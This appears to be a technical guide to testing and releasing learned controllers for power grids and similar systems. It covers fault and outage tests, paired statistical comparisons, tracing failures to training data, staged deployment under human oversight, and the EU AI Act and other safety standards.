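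Some faults defeat every controller. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) attributes 4,057 of 39,635 failures to the loss of one particular line. Losing it always overloads the neighbouring lines and starts a cascade within three steps, and the simulator doesn't let a controller disconnect consumers to prevent this. Such faults belong in the report as weaknesses of the grid, but they don't help to compare controllers.

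A sweep can also show what to add to the training data. *PFΔ* (2025) found that models trained to calculate power flows on an intact grid generally did poorly when one or two elements were missing. Training on single outages improved the results for both single and double outages. The engineer then needs outages that were not used in training to test how the controller handles unfamiliar ones. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) keeps a separate set of network configurations for this purpose and distinguishes planned outages from sudden ones.

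### Changed conditions

Sensor faults change what the controller reads but not the system itself. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tested the rebuilt version of the Huawei controller with such faults on a 14-substation grid. In the random tests, a program set individual readings to zero or multiplied them by a random factor, for half an hour on average. The controller kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time, except at the highest fault rate. Both fell below 30% when a second program, trained by reinforcement learning, chose which faults to cause and when.

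Random sensor faults can therefore make a controller look much safer than a deliberate search would. Part of the difference may come from the size of the faults, because the learning program could also replace readings with very large numbers. The study did not test the rule-based expert, so it does not show whether the network was more fragile than the rules.

Delays need a separate test. If the tank heats by 2 °C a minute and its temperature reading arrives five minutes late, the true temperature is already 90 °C when the controller receives a reading of 80 °C. The engineer can increase the delay step by step until each controller fails, then repeat the test at low pressure.

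Adding equipment to a grid can increase a model's errors more than removing it. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) evaluated three large pretrained models that predict power flows or suitable generator settings. One model's error rose up to 5.5 times after lines were removed and up to 20 times after a line was added, probably because its training data included outages but no additions. Outages weaken the connections in a grid while a new line strengthens them, so no mixture of the training grids resembles the enlarged one.

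An average can also hide this kind of failure. After a short new line was added, another model's error in predicted generating cost stayed at 1.1%. But at the nearest generators, the violation of limits on reactive power, which supports the grid's voltage, rose from 23% to 482% of the permitted range. These models make predictions and do not control a grid, so the numbers do not apply to a controller, but they show that tests with missing lines cannot replace tests with new ones.

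A new simulator version belongs in this group too, since one was enough to make the original Senior perform poorly.

### Runtime checks on and off

Each earlier test should run twice, once with the runtime checks and once without them. Four outcomes are possible:

| Checks off | Checks on | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | The network copes without help in this test |
| Fails | Survives | Protection depends on the checks, so they must stay on |
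| Survives | Fails | A check blocks a necessary action or responds too slowly |
| Fails | Fails | The checks miss the danger, act too late or have no safe option |

An engineer who tests only the complete system can easily miss the third outcome. The runs should also include faults that could mislead both the network and the check, such as a broken pressure sensor that both read. If they share a sensor, they are not independent safeguards for the tank.

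The test programme must also count how often a check finds no acceptable action. Hassouna and colleagues built a version of their imitator that performs an N-1 check during operation, which the Senior lacked. It simulates the network's ten most probable actions, each with and without a line failure, and chooses the one with the lowest worst-case load. If every action would lead to an overload after some failure, it ignores the N-1 results and uses the ordinary prediction, so the controller acts without N-1 security even though the check has run.

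### A paired comparison

Suppose the expert and the fine-tuned controller each run the same 10,000 scenarios. The expert fails 40 times and the network 25 times, which looks like a clear improvement. Matching the results scenario by scenario gives a different picture:

| | Network survives | Network fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survives | 9,945 | 15 | 9,960 |
| Expert fails | 30 | 10 | 40 |
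| Total | 9,975 | 25 | 10,000 |

The network prevents 30 of the expert's failures and adds 15 of its own. The totals show only the net gain of 15.

McNemar's test uses just the 45 scenarios in which the results differ. If the two controllers were equally reliable, each of these would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 30, in either direction, is

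$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{15}\binom{45}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{45} \approx 0.036$$

The network is therefore probably more reliable on this mix of scenarios. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 2 to 28 fewer failures per 10,000. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.06, because it would allow for the possibility that one controller had faced harder scenarios by chance.

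Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, used this test to compare simulated driving agents from 40 shared starting positions. In one task, the original agent reached the goal from all 40 positions and an altered version from 27. The original did better in all 13 cases where the results differed, which would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 tests. They also corrected for making 12 comparisons, since testing many pairs makes a chance result more likely. An engineer should apply such a correction before claiming an improvement, but should not use it to dismiss a new failure.

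The 15 new failures can be unacceptable even if the drop in total failures is statistically significant. Suppose low coolant pressure occurs in 20 of the 10,000 scenarios and causes 12 of the 15. The network then fails in at least 60% of low-pressure scenarios, while the expert might survive them all. If the expert did, and an ageing pump made low pressure five times as common, the network would fail in about 73 of 10,000 scenarios and the expert still in about 40. At the original frequency of low pressure, a runtime check that prevented those 12 failures would cut the network's total from 25 to 13.

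The overall test cannot distinguish this pattern from 15 unrelated accidents, so someone has to examine the failures one at a time:

1. Rerun the scenario with new random events. If the network now usually survives, the failure may have been bad luck.
2. Run the imitator on the original scenario to see whether the problem existed before PPO.
3. Hand control to the expert at successively earlier points. The latest point from which it still survives shows when the network's choices became decisive.
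4. Look for a safeguard that should have acted there, and test whether restoring it prevents the failure.
5. Group the failures by cause and add them to the permanent test set.

### How grid controllers fail

In 2024, Lehna and colleagues analysed failures on a much larger scale. They ran three controllers on a grid with 118 substations, using 1,662 week-long scenarios and ten random seeds. The first controller did nothing, the second was the Senior, and the third extended the Senior by searching for better layouts of the whole grid before lines became critically loaded. They described each failure by how the grid had changed between the start of the run and the step before the collapse, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the failures into five groups.

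| Main feature before the failure | Doing nothing | Senior | Extended Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many changed substations | 1,573 | 7,191 | 6,676 |
| Lower consumption | 4,345 | 2,239 | 2,508 |
| Disconnected lines | 9,225 | 1,360 | 1,424 |
| Much higher generation | 178 | 121 | 106 |
| Higher flow on lines | 1,153 | 784 | 752 |
| All failures | 16,474 | 11,695 | 11,466 |

With 16,620 runs per controller, the failure rates were about 99% for doing nothing, 70% for the Senior and 69% for its extension. The Senior had 85% fewer failures in the disconnected-lines group, but over four times as many in the group with many changed substations.

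Switching did not necessarily cause all of the Senior's failures in that group. A controller that switches often will usually have changed several substations by the time it fails, whatever the cause. The group also contains 1,573 failures of the controller that did nothing, so the group's name cannot describe the cause of every failure in it. An engineer could test whether switching was the cause by restoring the original layout shortly before each failure and checking whether the grid survives.

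The study also omits the most useful comparison, which is with the rule-based expert. The do-nothing baseline survived only 146 runs, so comparing the Senior with it can reveal very few failures that the Senior introduced. A paired comparison with the expert could reveal many more.

### Tracing a failure back to training

If the imitator already fails, the engineer may want to know which recordings taught it the wrong action. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, adapt a method called influence functions to this question. The method estimates how a safety measure would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training:

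$$I_i = -\nabla_\theta Q^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L_i$$

Here $Q$ measures how badly the controller violates its limits in a test run, and $L_i$ is the cloning loss on demonstration $i$. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss around the final weights, which affects how far the weights would move if the demonstration were given more weight. A large positive score means this change would make the violation worse. The full method combines this score with two others that account for how early errors affect later states.

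The researchers inserted faulty demonstrations into the training data for six simulated control tasks and checked whether the method ranked them above the good ones. Guessing would give a ranking score of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. In a building-heating task with 10% faulty data, the method scored 0.92 and ordinary influence functions scored 0.50. Across all 24 settings, the method did better in 18, tied in two and did worse in four. Each setting had only three training runs, and in some settings the results varied greatly between runs.

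The method can find bad demonstrations but not missing ones, so it cannot find the cause if the safeguard was lost because the recordings contain no low-pressure states. *CUPID* (2025) applies a similar idea to robot demonstrations. It measures their effect on closed-loop performance because the cloning loss does not always reflect that performance.

Tracing a failure back through PPO training is harder. *BXRL* (2026) describes a method that scores the training records behind a PPO update, but only for the current batch. The method cannot measure how an update changed the data collected later. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) states that no known evaluation of such methods for reinforcement learning reports how results vary between training runs.

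Irfan and colleagues did not have to estimate, because they studied an agent that stores its values in a table and could replay its training exactly with some experiences left out. They examined 47 decisions taken shortly before an altered agent failed. In 46 of them, removing a small group of bad experiences from the original agent's training, or just the penalties attached to them, made that agent choose the failing action too. The median group contained a single experience. This supports the earlier argument that a controller may need to experience failures in training, but a neural network's training cannot be replayed as cleanly, because every update affects many states.

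For a PPO controller, testing saved versions is a simpler way to find when the protective response disappeared. If training saved 500 versions and the response disappeared at some point and never returned, an engineer can find the change in about nine tests by testing the middle version and repeatedly halving the remaining range. The engineer can then inspect the batches and settings from that part of training.

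### Releasing the controller in stages

A controller that passes in simulation can first run alongside the existing one. It receives live measurements and logs its choices, while the existing controller still operates the system. This can reveal missing inputs, slow responses and differences between real and simulated sensors. Each serious difference between the two controllers' choices also provides a starting state for a closed-loop test.

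Running the new controller alongside the existing one without using its outputs does not test it in closed loop, because the existing controller's actions determine which states come next. It also provides little evidence about rare conditions, since a condition that occurs once in 100,000 five-minute steps would appear only about once a year.

The next stage gives the controller limited authority. Tjhay and colleagues describe an arrangement for power grids in which the AI recommends an action and reports its predicted effect and its confidence. The human dispatcher can accept the action, ask for more information or choose a different action. Where decisions must be made too quickly for a person, the operator can restrict the controller to a few reversible actions or to periods when the system has plenty of spare capacity. The conditions for extending the controller's authority should be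 written down before the trial starts, so that nobody uses an uneventful month as the justification.

Monitoring continues at every stage. Warning signs include more interventions by the runtime checks, more disagreements with the expert, unfamiliar inputs, and growing differences between predicted and actual results. In the sensor tests by Tjhay and colleagues, the controller needed more actions to earn similar reward under random faults, so a rise in the number of actions can be a warning even when reward looks normal.

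A model's internal consistency is a poor substitute for such measurements. When Jolotia and Pareek lengthened some power lines, one model kept giving the same answer because its inputs did not include the lines' electrical properties. The mismatch in its own power-flow equations stayed at 136 megawatts while its real error grew.

Failure predictors can help, but they need testing on ordinary operation. Lehna and colleagues trained one that distinguished surviving states from imminent failures with 87% accuracy, using data in which half of the states preceded failures. If it wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary states, a grid operator would get about 37 false alarms a day. The real number might be lower, because the surviving states were chosen for their high line loads and may have been harder to classify. Warning time is also limited. Twenty-five minutes before a failure, the predictor still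 estimated a 38% chance of survival on average.

Every retraining produces a new controller, even if the engineer meant to correct only one response. The engineer then has to repeat all five tests and run a paired comparison with the version being replaced. New inputs, equipment or simulator software require the same tests and comparison. The previous version and the expert should stay available so that operators can switch back at once.

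### Rules and standards

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as electricity, gas and water supply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the start of the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, the rules start on 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

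The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and those whose failure would endanger health and safety. AI used only to improve performance is normally excluded unless its failure would create such a danger, so a controller trained to save energy could still be high-risk. Recital 55 of the original Act, reproduced by DATUREX, describes safety components of infrastructure as protecting it without being necessary for it to function. That description fits a separate pressure monitor better than a controller that runs the system, so operators may need legal advice on how their controller is classified.

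Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training and test data, keep technical records and logs, allow human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not prescribe the tests, and Tjhay and colleagues point out that it gives no detailed method for assessing robustness. The amendment cites delays in preparing technical standards as a reason for postponing the rules. Systems already in use before the new date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The article on existing systems does not specify whether retraining alone counts as a significant change.

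Aviation has its own rules, and the amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes those rules for AI safety components. In 2024 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them. In it, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system may operate and to show that the training and test data represent those conditions.

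For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a system misjudges an unusual scene. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A safeguard lost during fine-tuning fits this description, since the software and hardware may both work as built. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe, backed by evidence. It sets no pass mark for a particular road test. Developers are also expected to keep checking the argument against experience after release.
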